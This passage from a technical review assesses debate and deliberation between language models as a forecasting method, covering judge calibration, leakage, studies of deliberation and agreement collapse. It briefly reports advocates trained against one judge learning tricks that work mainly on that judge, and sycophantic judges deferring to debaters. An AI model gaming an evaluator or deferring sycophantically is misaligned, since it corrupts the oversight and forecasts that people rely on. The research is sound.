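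*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits the slope only on questions that had resolved by the forecast date, and makes no correction until it has 150 outcomes. It also fits a separate correction for each category of question and blends it with the overall one. The category's correction gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of past questions in that category, so with 50 questions it gets half the weight.

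Using a slope from someone else's model is riskier. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed slope of √3, about 1.73, which earlier researchers had used to correct hedging. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A designer's own slope can also go out of date if they change the judge, advocates or type of question.

Without an intercept, the slope pulls every forecast toward 50%, which can be the wrong direction for rare events. A slope of 0.7 turns 5% into 11%, even if the judge's forecasts for rare events were accurate and it was overconfident only about others. Leakage makes the fitted slope too high for new questions, because the judge's confident forecasts will look justified if it had access to the outcomes of some past questions.

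Some models' probabilities need little correction. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro, although preliminary results for Kimi K2.5 showed a small gain.

### One judge, several judges and the earlier forecasts

A single judge should read both sides together. In Arnesen and colleagues' tests, the judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant's arguments. Averaging its separate verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer, raised accuracy to 72%, and showing the judge both sets of arguments at once raised accuracy to 75%. Debate, in which each side could also reply to the other, reached 77%, so most of the gain came from having both sides to compare.

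Using more judges reduces random variation in the forecast, and different models may also have different biases. Averaging up to five runs improved forecasts in Murphy's tests. But all the judges read the same transcript, so if it omits a decisive document, they will all miss it. Because the judges share the same evidence, the designer should average their log-odds rather than add up their shifts from the prior, which would count that evidence more than once.

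The judges should give their numbers without seeing each other's. When models deliberate in turn, the first speaker has more influence on the group's answer, according to *When Order Matters* (2026). One more model can then read the separate verdicts and write its own. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, reading four verdicts made GPT-4o-mini less sensitive to order, raising its consistency from 79% to 85%. Murphy tried a similar step for forecasts, passing the reasoning from several runs to a model that could do its own searches. In preliminary tests, this did worse than a simple average.

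Some evidence supports inventing different personalities for the judges, as the courtroom forecaster does with its jurors. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time after debate, but 77% to 79% when it played one of the human participants. However, the personas included the participants' beliefs about COVID-19, which bear directly on the claims. Giving a juror an invented age and profession may not improve a forecast about a port strike.

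The designer can also blend the verdict with the forecasts made before the debate. If the independent forecasts had a median of 40% and the corrected verdict is 58%, averaging the log-odds equally gives 49%. A logistic regression fitted to past questions, with both numbers as inputs, can supply better weights. A weight near zero on the verdict would suggest that the debate added nothing. The two weights shouldn't both be 1, because the verdict already reflects much of the same information as the earlier forecasts.

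The evidence for blending comes from research that didn't involve debate. On 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, correcting an outside forecast with Platt scaling gave a Brier score of 0.0757, and a learned rule that also used language-model inputs lowered it to 0.0732. The gain is small, but the baseline had already been recalibrated, so the gain isn't just a correction for overconfidence.

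A sensible starting point is therefore to have one judge read both orders, then to blend its probabilities with the earlier forecasts. This takes two judge calls and no new forecasts. Having three judge models read both orders would take six calls, which is worthwhile only if it improves scores on past questions.

### Training the judge on resolved questions

Forecasting questions eventually resolve, so a designer can run debates on hundreds of them, record the outcomes and train the judge to lower its log loss or Brier score. In AI oversight, people most need a judge for questions nobody can answer, so there are no correct labels to train on. Arnesen and colleagues had to train their judge on human verdicts.

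But the judge learns little from each outcome, just as an advocate gets a noisy reward from it. So training will probably need more debates than it would on questions with known answers.

Simple corrections work best when there are few labelled examples. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a straight-line correction with a flexible one for scores that models gave on a scale from 1 to 5. The straight line was the better choice with 100 labelled examples, but the flexible method did better on every measure with 1,500. Forecasting outcomes are noisier than those labels, so the flexible method would probably need more examples to become the better choice in forecasting.

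Training may make a separate slope unnecessary. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), recalibration lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but improved those of three trained models by at most 0.007.

To avoid leakage, the questions must have resolved after the judge model's training data ends. The final test should use questions from an even later period.

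Training the advocates as well also risks teaching them what works on one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to maximise the judge's confidence in its side. When trained as a debater, the model learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. When trained as a consultant instead, it quoted less and didn't make the judge more accurate.

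Arnesen and colleagues then showed the transcripts to a different model, GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. The debater versions that won most often with the first judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge they trained against. Forecasting advocates could learn similar tricks, so anyone who trains them should check their transcripts with a second judge and refit the slope after each round of training.

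## Results on forecasting questions

A limited search of the literature found no controlled test of debate as a forecasting method. Such a test would compare the judge's score with the score of a method using less compute. The studies that score models' forecasts test deliberation, or a mixture of criticism and averaging, so they provide only indirect evidence about debate.

Some systems closely resemble debate with a judge. The bull and bear researchers of TradingAgents argue before a facilitator, but the experiment measured trading profits. The courtroom forecaster comes with no scores. In *Debate-Feedback* (2025), a judge model reads the facts of a legal case and gives a probability for the judgment. Two other models argue opposite sides, a fourth rates the reliability of their arguments, and the judge revises its probability only if that rating passes a threshold. A forecasting system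 could copy this safeguard, but predicting a judgment from a written case is a different task from predicting an event from incomplete news.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a single model to write a three-turn debate about a forecasting question and then analyse the arguments. The debate still has opposing sides, but there is no separate judge because the same model writes and weighs the arguments.

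Four studies come closer to measuring whether an exchange between models improves forecasts. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* and *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* test deliberation. *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025) has copies of one model talk in pairs. *Exploring Cross-Debate Between LLMs to Improve the Forecasting of Financial Market Indicators* (Chang and Chung, 2026) has one model challenge another's forecasts.

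| Study | What the models did | Assigned sides | Separate judge | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* | Three models read each other's forecasts and revised | No | No | Probabilities |
| *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* | The same, with different documents for each model | No | No | Probabilities |
| *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* | Twenty copies of one model talked in pairs | No | No | Probabilities |
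| Chang and Chung | One model defended its forecasts and another challenged them | Partly | No | Prices and rates |

### Three models reading each other's forecasts

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm) tested groups of three models on all 202 resolved yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of these models. Each member forecast alone, read the other two members' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Members were told that they did not have to change their forecasts. The group's forecast, both before and after the exchange, was the median of its members' forecasts.

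Schneider and Schramm also varied the evidence each member read. Gemini 2.5 Pro condensed comments from Metaculus into three packets for each question. For a question about weekly unemployment claims in the US, one packet gave the latest claims, another described job cuts and weak hiring, and the third listed the states with the largest changes. In two of the four conditions every member read all three packets, and in the other two each member read a different one.

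| Group | Packets | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | One each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | All shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | One each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | All shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Only the mixed groups with shared packets improved significantly. Their gain of 0.020 is small, equivalent to a rise from about 60.6% to 61.8% in the geometric mean probability they gave to the actual outcomes. Their Brier score fell from 0.162 to 0.153 (p = 0.014).

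The evidence for this gain is also weaker than the p-value suggests. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests, one per condition, and did not adjust for the chance that one would look significant by luck. Multiplying the p-values by four, the simplest correction, gives 0.068 for log loss and 0.056 for the Brier score. The gain was just as large when mixed groups divided the packets, but the results varied twice as much from question to question, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

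Copies of one model did not improve in either condition. According to the text, these tests used 606 group forecasts, three for each question. But the reported t values fit a sample of 202, as does the breakdown by model, which lists 67 questions for GPT-5, 67 for Claude and 68 for Gemini. With 202 observations, the increase of 0.020 is inconclusive, whereas with 606 independent observations it would have had a p-value of about 0.01 and deliberation between copies would look harmful.

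Most of that increase came from Gemini. With shared packets, groups of Gemini copies got worse by 0.052, while the GPT-5 groups got worse by 0.009 and the Claude groups improved by 0.002. None of these changes is significant on its own. Each model also answered a different third of the questions, so the breakdown can't show which model deliberates best. It also can't show whether a mixed group beats the best single model.

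The mixed groups could have improved without using each other's reasons. Suppose three models forecast 20%, 30% and 70%. The median is 30% and the mean is 40%. If each model moves halfway to the mean, the forecasts become 30%, 35% and 55%, and the median rises to 35%. A different averaging formula would have had roughly the same effect without deliberation. Copies of one model usually disagree less, so the same movement would change their median less. Schneider and Schramm did not compare deliberation with other formulas or with six independent forecasts, which would have taken the same number of model calls.

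The packets made no clear difference. In the mixed groups, the average log loss of individual forecasts was 0.567 with no packets and 0.529 with all three (p = 0.33). In the groups of copies, it fell by only 0.008 (p = 0.83). The summaries may have left out what was useful in the comments, although Schneider and Schramm thought the models' reasons looked better when the models had more information. Either way, the experiment could not test whether deliberation helps models pool what they know, which was one of its main aims.

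Models forecasting alone also considered both sides, because the first prompt asked each model to describe one way the event might happen and one way it might not, and to explain why its forecast was not higher or lower. A debate takes several times as much compute, so it would have to add something beyond this to be worthwhile.

### Giving each model different evidence

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues mainly study the pooling of evidence. They took 375 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and collected up to 30 short web page extracts for each. Every method used the same extracts, so none had the advantage of a better search.

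In the main version, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all read the half of the extracts that best match the wording of the question, and the system divides the other half among them. With 30 extracts, each copy reads 15 shared ones and 5 of its own. The copies forecast, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The system then averages their log-odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 50%.

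A simple model motivates dividing the evidence among forecasters. Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that forecasters make different ones. If three forecasters' errors have variance σ² and correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + 2r)/3. In the model, identical evidence makes r equal to 1, so averaging gains nothing. If half of the evidence is shared, and shared and unshared evidence are equally noisy, r falls to 0.5 and the variance of the average falls to two thirds of σ². But the model also implies that dividing the evidence halves σ², which would mean that each forecaster becomes more accurate by reading less. A real forecaster who misses 10 of 30 extracts could easily become less accurate.

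The experiment compared many versions on the same questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One model, no extracts | 0.201 |
| One model, all extracts | 0.216 |
| Three copies, all extracts, deliberation, simple average | 0.202 |
| Three copies, all extracts, deliberation, weighted average | 0.193 |
| Three copies, divided extracts, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Three copies, divided extracts, exchange of forecasts only | 0.211 |
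| Three copies, divided extracts, exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |

Exchanging reasons made the largest difference. Copies that saw only each other's numerical forecasts did no better than copies that saw nothing. This is encouraging for debate, where advocates also give reasons and need not give a number. The full exchange also improved other models' forecasts. Over three runs each, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.209 to 0.204 for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

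The benefit of dividing the extracts is less certain. Dividing them lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.178, but the 0.178 seems to come from a lucky run. Another table gives an average of 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, for what appears to be the same model and settings. If scores with shared extracts vary as much, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.015 between two single runs. The same doubt applies to the other settings Li and colleagues tested, such as how many extracts to share, because most of those differences were between 0.010 and 0.018.

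Li and colleagues claim an improvement of 12% to 18% over the strongest alternatives. The 18% comes from comparing their method's score of 0.178 with the 0.216 scored by the single model that read everything. The single model that read nothing did better, at 0.201, but the published significance tests don't include it. The improvement over that model is 11%, or 6% using the three-run average.

Two of the other methods in the comparison resemble parts of a debate. One prompted a model to list arguments for and against, weigh them, and check its own calibration. Three runs of this prompt, combined by a formula, scored 0.238. In the other, ten copies of a model made independent forecasts, and an eleventh read their reasoning, identified their disagreements and gave a final forecast. The system used that forecast if the eleventh copy was highly confident and otherwise used the average, which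 gave a score of 0.247 overall. The eleventh copy is the closest to a separate judge in these experiments, but the forecasters whose reasoning it read had no assigned sides. The score doesn't show that the eleventh copy made the forecasts worse, because Li and colleagues don't report a score for the plain average of the ten forecasts. Differences in the prompts may matter more, since two methods that simply combined five forecasts scored 0.221 and 0.245.

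A more serious problem is that some questions were hardly forecasts. The extracts only had to predate the market's resolution, rather than a forecast date before the event, so they could report what had already happened. One question was whether a cryptocurrency sale called MegaETH would attract commitments above $1.8 billion. One of the copies cited a page showing that the market had already resolved NO, which is clear leakage. In four of the five worked examples in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, the extracts described events that settled or nearly settled the question.

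A similar sale, by a project called Monad, shows how the exchange worked. The question was whether commitments would fall between $1.8 billion and $2 billion. Two copies had read about a record-breaking, oversubscribed sale and gave YES 97% and 93%. The third had an official page listing commitments of $276 million and gave YES 1%. After reading its reasons, the other two also gave 1%. An advocate for NO could persuade a judge in the same way by quoting that page. But the reading experiments already showed this kind of success, where one participant has a document containing the answer. It provides little evidence about questions where no such document exists yet. Even on questions of fact, the benefit isn't reliable, since *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found independent votes more accurate than deliberation for establishing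 how markets had resolved.

### Conversation compared with simple hedging

An exchange between models could also improve their scores by making their forecasts less confident. The anonymous paper *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* tested this on 483 yes/no questions from Manifold, written before 2024 and resolved later. It used six open models released in 2024, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Twenty copies of one model talked in pairs over four rounds, kept a short list of points from their conversations, and then forecast. The copies had no assigned sides and no documents to read.

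The researchers compared conversation with a formula that pulls every forecast towards 50%:

adjusted forecast = (1 − λ) × forecast + λ × 0.5

Forecasts are unchanged at λ = 0 and all become 50% at λ = 1. The researchers looked for the λ that gave the best Brier score, both for forecasts made without conversation and for those made after it.

| Model | Brier score alone | Brier score after conversation | Best λ alone | Best λ after conversation |
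|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.327 | 0.319 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.342 | 0.275 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.445 | 0.319 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.354 | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.375 | 0.342 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The main results list 0.282 for Llama 3.1 8B alone, but the appendix gives 0.342, which is consistent with the reported improvement of 19.7%. Conversation significantly improved the forecasts of this model and the two smaller Qwen models. After the researchers applied the best λ to both sets of forecasts, the differences were no longer significant. They conclude that conversation only makes models hedge, which a formula can do with almost no computation.

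The conclusion seems right for these six models. If λ is the best value for forecasts with a Brier score of B, the adjusted forecasts score 0.25 − (1 − λ)²(B − 0.25)/(2λ − 1). With the table's values, this formula gives Llama 3.1 8B a score of 0.237 alone and 0.227 after conversation, so it may have learned a little from conversation. Llama 3.1 70B's adjusted score is worse after conversation, at 0.247 compared with 0.237 alone. The six models average 0.237 alone and 0.239 after conversation. This is only a rough check, because the researchers fitted λ on 80% of the questions.

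The finding may not extend to better forecasters. Every score in the table is worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and the formula improved these forecasts mainly by moving them close to 50%. With λ = 0.97, it turns a forecast of 99% into 51%. Any two sets of forecasts this close to 50% will score about the same, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement in reasoning. The baseline may also have been unusually poor, because the prompt for lone forecasts included one solved example whose answer was yes, which may have pushed weak models towards YES.

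Much of the gain didn't depend on conversation. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote four arguments by itself before forecasting, its score improved from 0.342 to 0.288 (lower is better), compared with 0.275 after conversation. Qwen1.5 7B improved from 0.445 to 0.336 after writing arguments alone and to 0.319 after conversation. But Llama 3.1 70B got much worse when it wrote arguments alone, going from 0.355 to 0.449.

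Debate could produce the same illusion if two strong opposing cases merely make an overconfident judge less sure. To rule this out, researchers would have to correct the judge's first forecasts for overconfidence before comparing them with its forecasts after the debate.

### Two models on 75 financial indicators

In a method that Chang and Chung call a debate, Gemini 3 Pro forecast 75 financial indicators a week ahead: 15 each of stock indices, exchange rates, commodities, cryptocurrencies and government bond yields. ChatGPT 5.2 then rated its confidence in each forecast from 0 to 1. If the rating was below 0.7, ChatGPT gave its reasons and proposed a different number. Gemini could defend its forecast or change it, and the exchange lasted up to three rounds. The system used the number the models agreed on, or the average of their last numbers if they still disagreed.

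The forecasts are prices and rates, not probabilities, so a Brier score doesn't apply. Chang and Chung instead divide the smaller of the forecast and the actual value by the larger, so a forecast of 90 scores 0.9 if the actual value is 100. Averaged over seven days, the score was 0.777 for Gemini's first forecasts and 0.808 after the exchange. In three further weeks, the score rose by 0.025 to 0.031.

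The debate gave Gemini a second model and several more calls, so this comparison doesn't show that arguing helped. ChatGPT might have made better forecasts by itself, or the average of one forecast from each model might have done just as well. Averaging several Gemini runs might also have helped. Chang and Chung tested none of these alternatives and list repeated runs among the baselines for future work.

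A simple baseline, repeating the current price, casts doubt on these results. For three quarters of the indicators, the standard deviation of the daily changes was below 1.33%. If the daily changes are independent, the standard deviation over seven days is at most about 3.5%, so the baseline would typically have scored about 0.97 or better on those indicators. Gemini's score of 0.777 means that its forecasts were off by roughly a fifth. Its input consisted of 20 to 23 transcripts of statements by political and economic leaders, without a price history, so it may have lacked the current prices. If ChatGPT had more accurate price information, the exchange could have improved the score without either model predicting anything.

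The results by type of asset fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. ChatGPT objected to 514 of the 525 initial forecasts, so its objections can't have helped much to separate good forecasts from bad ones. For cryptocurrencies, the exchange ended with the better of the two models' numbers in 89 of 98 cases. For stock indices, it did so in only 29 of 104. The rate for the other three types was between 65% and 70%. The improvement was statistically significant on five of the seven days, but the test treats the 75 indicators as independent. Prices of different cryptocurrencies often move together, which makes the p-values too small.

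Trading results are even harder to interpret, because profits depend on both how much a system bets and how good its forecasts are. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, the largest peak-to-trough loss was 5.33% for three agents that discussed their decisions, nearly half that of a single agent. A version with four agents and five rounds lost 0.27% overall. Neither figure shows whether the agents' probabilities improved.

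### What bot makers report

Forecasting tournaments avoid the leakage problem, but their organisers don't control how the bots work, so any evidence about methods comes from comparing bots whose makers made different choices.

In a survey of bot makers from the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, the correlation between a bot's score and its use of self-critique or red-teaming was −0.07, which was not significant. In self-critique, a model looks for mistakes in its own forecast, and in red-teaming, another model or prompt challenges the forecast. Neither requires the two advocates or separate judge used in debate. These methods could also have improved forecasts despite the near-zero correlation if makers with weaker models were more likely to use them.

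Bot makers disagree about debate. One called it "powerful", while another built a system with 13 roles, including a proponent and an opponent, and later dropped the design. Their impressions can't replace a comparison of the same bot with and without debate, because a bot usually changes in several ways between tournaments, such as using a newer model or a better search tool.

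## When debaters agree too soon

When models read each other's forecasts, their own forecasts usually move closer together. This should happen when one model cites a fact the others had missed. In agreement collapse, models converge on an answer because other models gave it, without new evidence, and the group looks more certain than the evidence justifies.

Suppose three models forecast whether a parliament will pass a housing bill before 1 July. Unwarranted agreement can have three causes:

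- One model says 60%, sees that the others said 20% and 25%, and gives way to social pressure.
- All three say about 20% because they share a mistaken belief, for example that the bill needs a two-thirds majority.
- In a debate, the YES advocate finds its side implausible and stops defending it, so the judge never reads the best case for the bill.

Debaters can share an error without any of them changing their forecast, so researchers who only count changed answers will miss it. Researchers also know little about how often debaters stop defending their assigned side. Carro and colleagues measured which side models choose to defend, but not whether advocates later abandon a side assigned to them.

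Nearly all the evidence below comes from deliberation, where models have no assigned side. Debate reduces the pressure on the debaters to agree, but the judge can still defer to them. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.639 between judges' sycophancy and how often disagreements they judged failed to produce the right answer. This may be because sycophantic judges copy the debaters, or because weaker judges are both more sycophantic and less accurate.

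### How often majorities change for better or worse

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) tracks how the majority answer changes during deliberation. Three copies of a model answered a hard multiple-choice question separately, then read each other's answers and could revise their own over three rounds. The researchers count any change from a correct majority to a wrong one as a collapse, whatever the cause, and any change from a wrong majority to a correct one as a correction.

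In 253 of 6,925 deliberations, the majority collapsed from a correct answer to a wrong one. All but two of these collapses occurred in the 6,525 deliberations among small open models, where about 8% of correct majorities turned wrong. Deliberation also corrected 804 of these models' wrong majorities, or about 24%, so it helped them on balance.

How often debate overturns a correct majority depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Sonnet lost 2% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8%. Corrections can offset these losses in overall accuracy. In one test of GLM-4.6, six collapses and five corrections moved accuracy only from 76.0% to 75.5%.

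In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the strength of arguments independently of social pressure. After a model answered a question, they sent it a message supporting a different answer, written at one of four levels of strength. Half of the messages added that most of the other experts had chosen that different answer. The table shows the results for five of the 22 models, on the same 188 questions. The last two columns show how many percentage points the share of revised answers changed when the message was one of the two stronger types and when it mentioned the majority.

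| Model | Answers revised | Effect of a stronger message | Effect of mentioning a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | +30 | +2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | +39 | +18 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53% | +45 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | +9 | +10 |

Across all 22 models, the median effect was 14 points for a stronger message and 2 points for a majority. In the version for locally run models, the stronger messages contain hardly any reasoning. The strongest insists that the other answer is definitely right and offers to explain the mistake "if needed". The test therefore partly measures how models respond to a confident tone, which is another form of social pressure. Even the messages that don't mention a majority tell the model that someone disagrees, so the gap between the two effects may not mean that models respond to reasons much more than to majorities.

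### Pressure or second thoughts

A model may also change its answer simply because someone asks it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after also reading their reasons.

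Copies of the model changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the remaining answers, 29% changed to another copy's answer when the model saw the answers without reasons. Some others changed to another copy's answer only when the model could read the reasons.

| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
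| Not alone, but on seeing the other answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on reading the reasons | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Counting every changed answer as conformity would have greatly overestimated conformity. The reasons were also of little help in telling good changes from bad ones. A majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies of the model had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasons, and reading the reasons took 57% more tokens.

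Li and colleagues found a small advantage for exchange in a similar comparison, but much of it came from breaking ties. When tied votes counted as wrong, copies that revised their answers alone were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate as a group than copies that read each other's answers. With partial credit for ties, the copies working alone ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. A forecaster doesn't need to break ties, because a set of probabilities always has a median.

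The GPT-4o experiment also shows how common shared errors are. All five copies started with the same answer on almost four fifths of the questions, and the published accuracies imply that roughly one in seven of these unanimous answers was wrong. On those questions, no copy had a different answer for the others to learn from.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studies deliberation on logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either, and the models have to work out which from the characters' statements. Teams of three models discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. The share of puzzles they solved rose from 17% to 69% for puzzles with four characters and from 3% to 36% for those with eight. Wu and colleagues didn't test models reconsidering alone, and a stronger model could break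 ties in the final vote, so the gains may not all come from discussion.

Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often, from 3.6% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 34.4% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute this to majority pressure, but each model in a wrong majority had reached its answer by itself before the discussion, so the low rates may also reflect shared errors. Models in a minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one, which suggests that they didn't simply follow the majority.

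Teams that disagreed at the start, with no clear majority, in the end identified about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles correctly, after adjusting for initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. In these puzzles, a model can check an objection against the statements. Models can rarely do this in forecasting, so a lone dissenter would probably find it harder to persuade the others.

Smaller groups don't necessarily avoid the problem. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and varied how many other answers each copy could see. Conformity was already high when each copy saw only two. In the worst case, the team voted for a wrong answer on 32% of all problems even though at least one copy had produced the right one. Copies that worked alone and corrected their own answers did at least as well as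 those that deliberated, and deliberation used two to three times as many tokens.

### When ten forecasters are worth about one

Averaging doesn't cancel errors that forecasters share. The earlier formula for three forecasters extends to n: if each error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

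m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.70, this is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding forecasters hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | No limit on forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The figure of 0.70 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on answers in a simulated market. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. Markets of 5 to 40 copies did about equally well.

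The researchers blame preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In Tulu 3, an open model, this stage raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

The 0.70 correlation may not apply to forecasting. The main tests used one small model and 50 questions per trial, none about future events. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which makes shared errors more likely. Each copy also saw the current market price before betting, which may have added some social pressure. When copies of the same model answered separately, the correlation was 0.59, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The formula also assumes every pair of forecasters is equally correlated.

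The correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is harder to measure on real forecasts because chance affects every forecaster's error in the same way. If the right probability is 70% and the event doesn't happen, every good forecaster misses in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters would have an error correlation of 1, although neither made a mistake. A designer can still compare pairs of copies of one model with pairs of different models on the same questions, since chance affects both kinds of pair.

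### Detecting collapse in probability forecasts

The designer can start by comparing the spread of the forecasts before and after the exchange. In the housing bill example, suppose the forecasts change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 25% | 25% |
| Model C | 60% | 30% |
| Standard deviation | 18 points | 4 points |
| Median | 25% | 25% |
| Log-odds average | 33% | 25% |

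The median doesn't reflect the change. The spread and the log-odds average do, but they don't show whether it was justified. Model C's odds fell from 1.5 to 0.43, which would be the right response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.29. The designer should look in the transcript for a fact that could justify such a large change. If Model A had quoted a notice that the government had postponed the final vote until September, even 30% would be too high. If Model C wrote only that the others had made good points, the change is probably collapse.

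Polite wording isn't enough to show that debaters have changed their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) instructed models discussing 50 opinion questions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Between 71% and 96% of friendly replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in more than 92% of comparisons, models ended with the option they had first chosen. The designer should therefore track the models' forecasts rather than how strongly they express agreement.

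A control run can show how much of the change came from the exchange. The designer asks another copy of Model C to reconsider its 60% without seeing the other forecasts. If the copy drops to 45%, the exchange accounts for only about half of the change.

Once questions resolve, the designer can check whether revisions moved toward the outcome or just toward the majority. One question is too little evidence to tell. Model C's revision from 60% to 30% worsens its Brier score by 0.33 if the bill passes and improves it by 0.27 if the bill fails. Over many such questions, the same revision improves the average score only if the events happen less than 45% of the time. The most useful revisions to check are those that moved toward the majority without citing a new fact. If these improve scores no more than revisions each model makes alone, the models are gaining nothing from each other's forecasts.

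None of these checks will detect an error that all the models shared from the start, because the spread of their forecasts is small before the debate and stays small. Repeatedly narrow spreads with poor scores are a warning sign, but finding the mistake takes a different model or new evidence.

The transcript shows when a debater has abandoned its assigned side, for example when the YES advocate concludes that a bill will fail. The designer can rerun the debate, and discard it if the advocate does this again.

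### What the remedies can fix

Recording sealed forecasts, which each model makes before it sees any others, preserves dissent that an exchange might erase. Blending them with the later verdict is better than relying on them alone, because the exchange also corrects errors. Li and colleagues calculated that always keeping the small open models' initial majority would have prevented all 251 collapses but lost all 804 corrections. That would be worthwhile only if a collapse did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction.

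Telling models to resist the group has a similar drawback, because a model that resists bad challenges may also resist good ones. An instruction to judge only the logic and ignore group agreement cut the share of answers that Llama 3.1 8B revised from 69% to 40%, but hardly affected Qwen3-32B. When Hao and colleagues tried to reduce conformity, models made fewer helpful changes as well as fewer harmful ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

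The most direct way to reduce shared errors is to use different models. In tests by Begin and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Even at 0.40, ten forecasters are worth only about 2.2 independent ones. Different models probably still share errors because they learned from much of the same text. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing models has a drawback if some are weak. In the logic puzzles, diversity gave strong teams a modest advantage but couldn't make up for a lack of strong models. The forecasting evidence is also limited, since Schneider and Schramm found a significant gain in only one of their two mixed-group conditions.

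Dividing the evidence among the debaters can help when their shared error comes from a misleading document or a poor search. It can't correct a mistaken belief that all the models acquired in training unless a document contradicts that belief. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* reports better scores with divided evidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

Assigning sides gives at least one advocate a reason to look for evidence against the prevailing view. In the housing example, a YES advocate might read the parliamentary rules and discover that the bill needs only a simple majority. But if both advocates and the judge are copies of the same model, they may all make the same mistake about the rules, and the debate won't address it.

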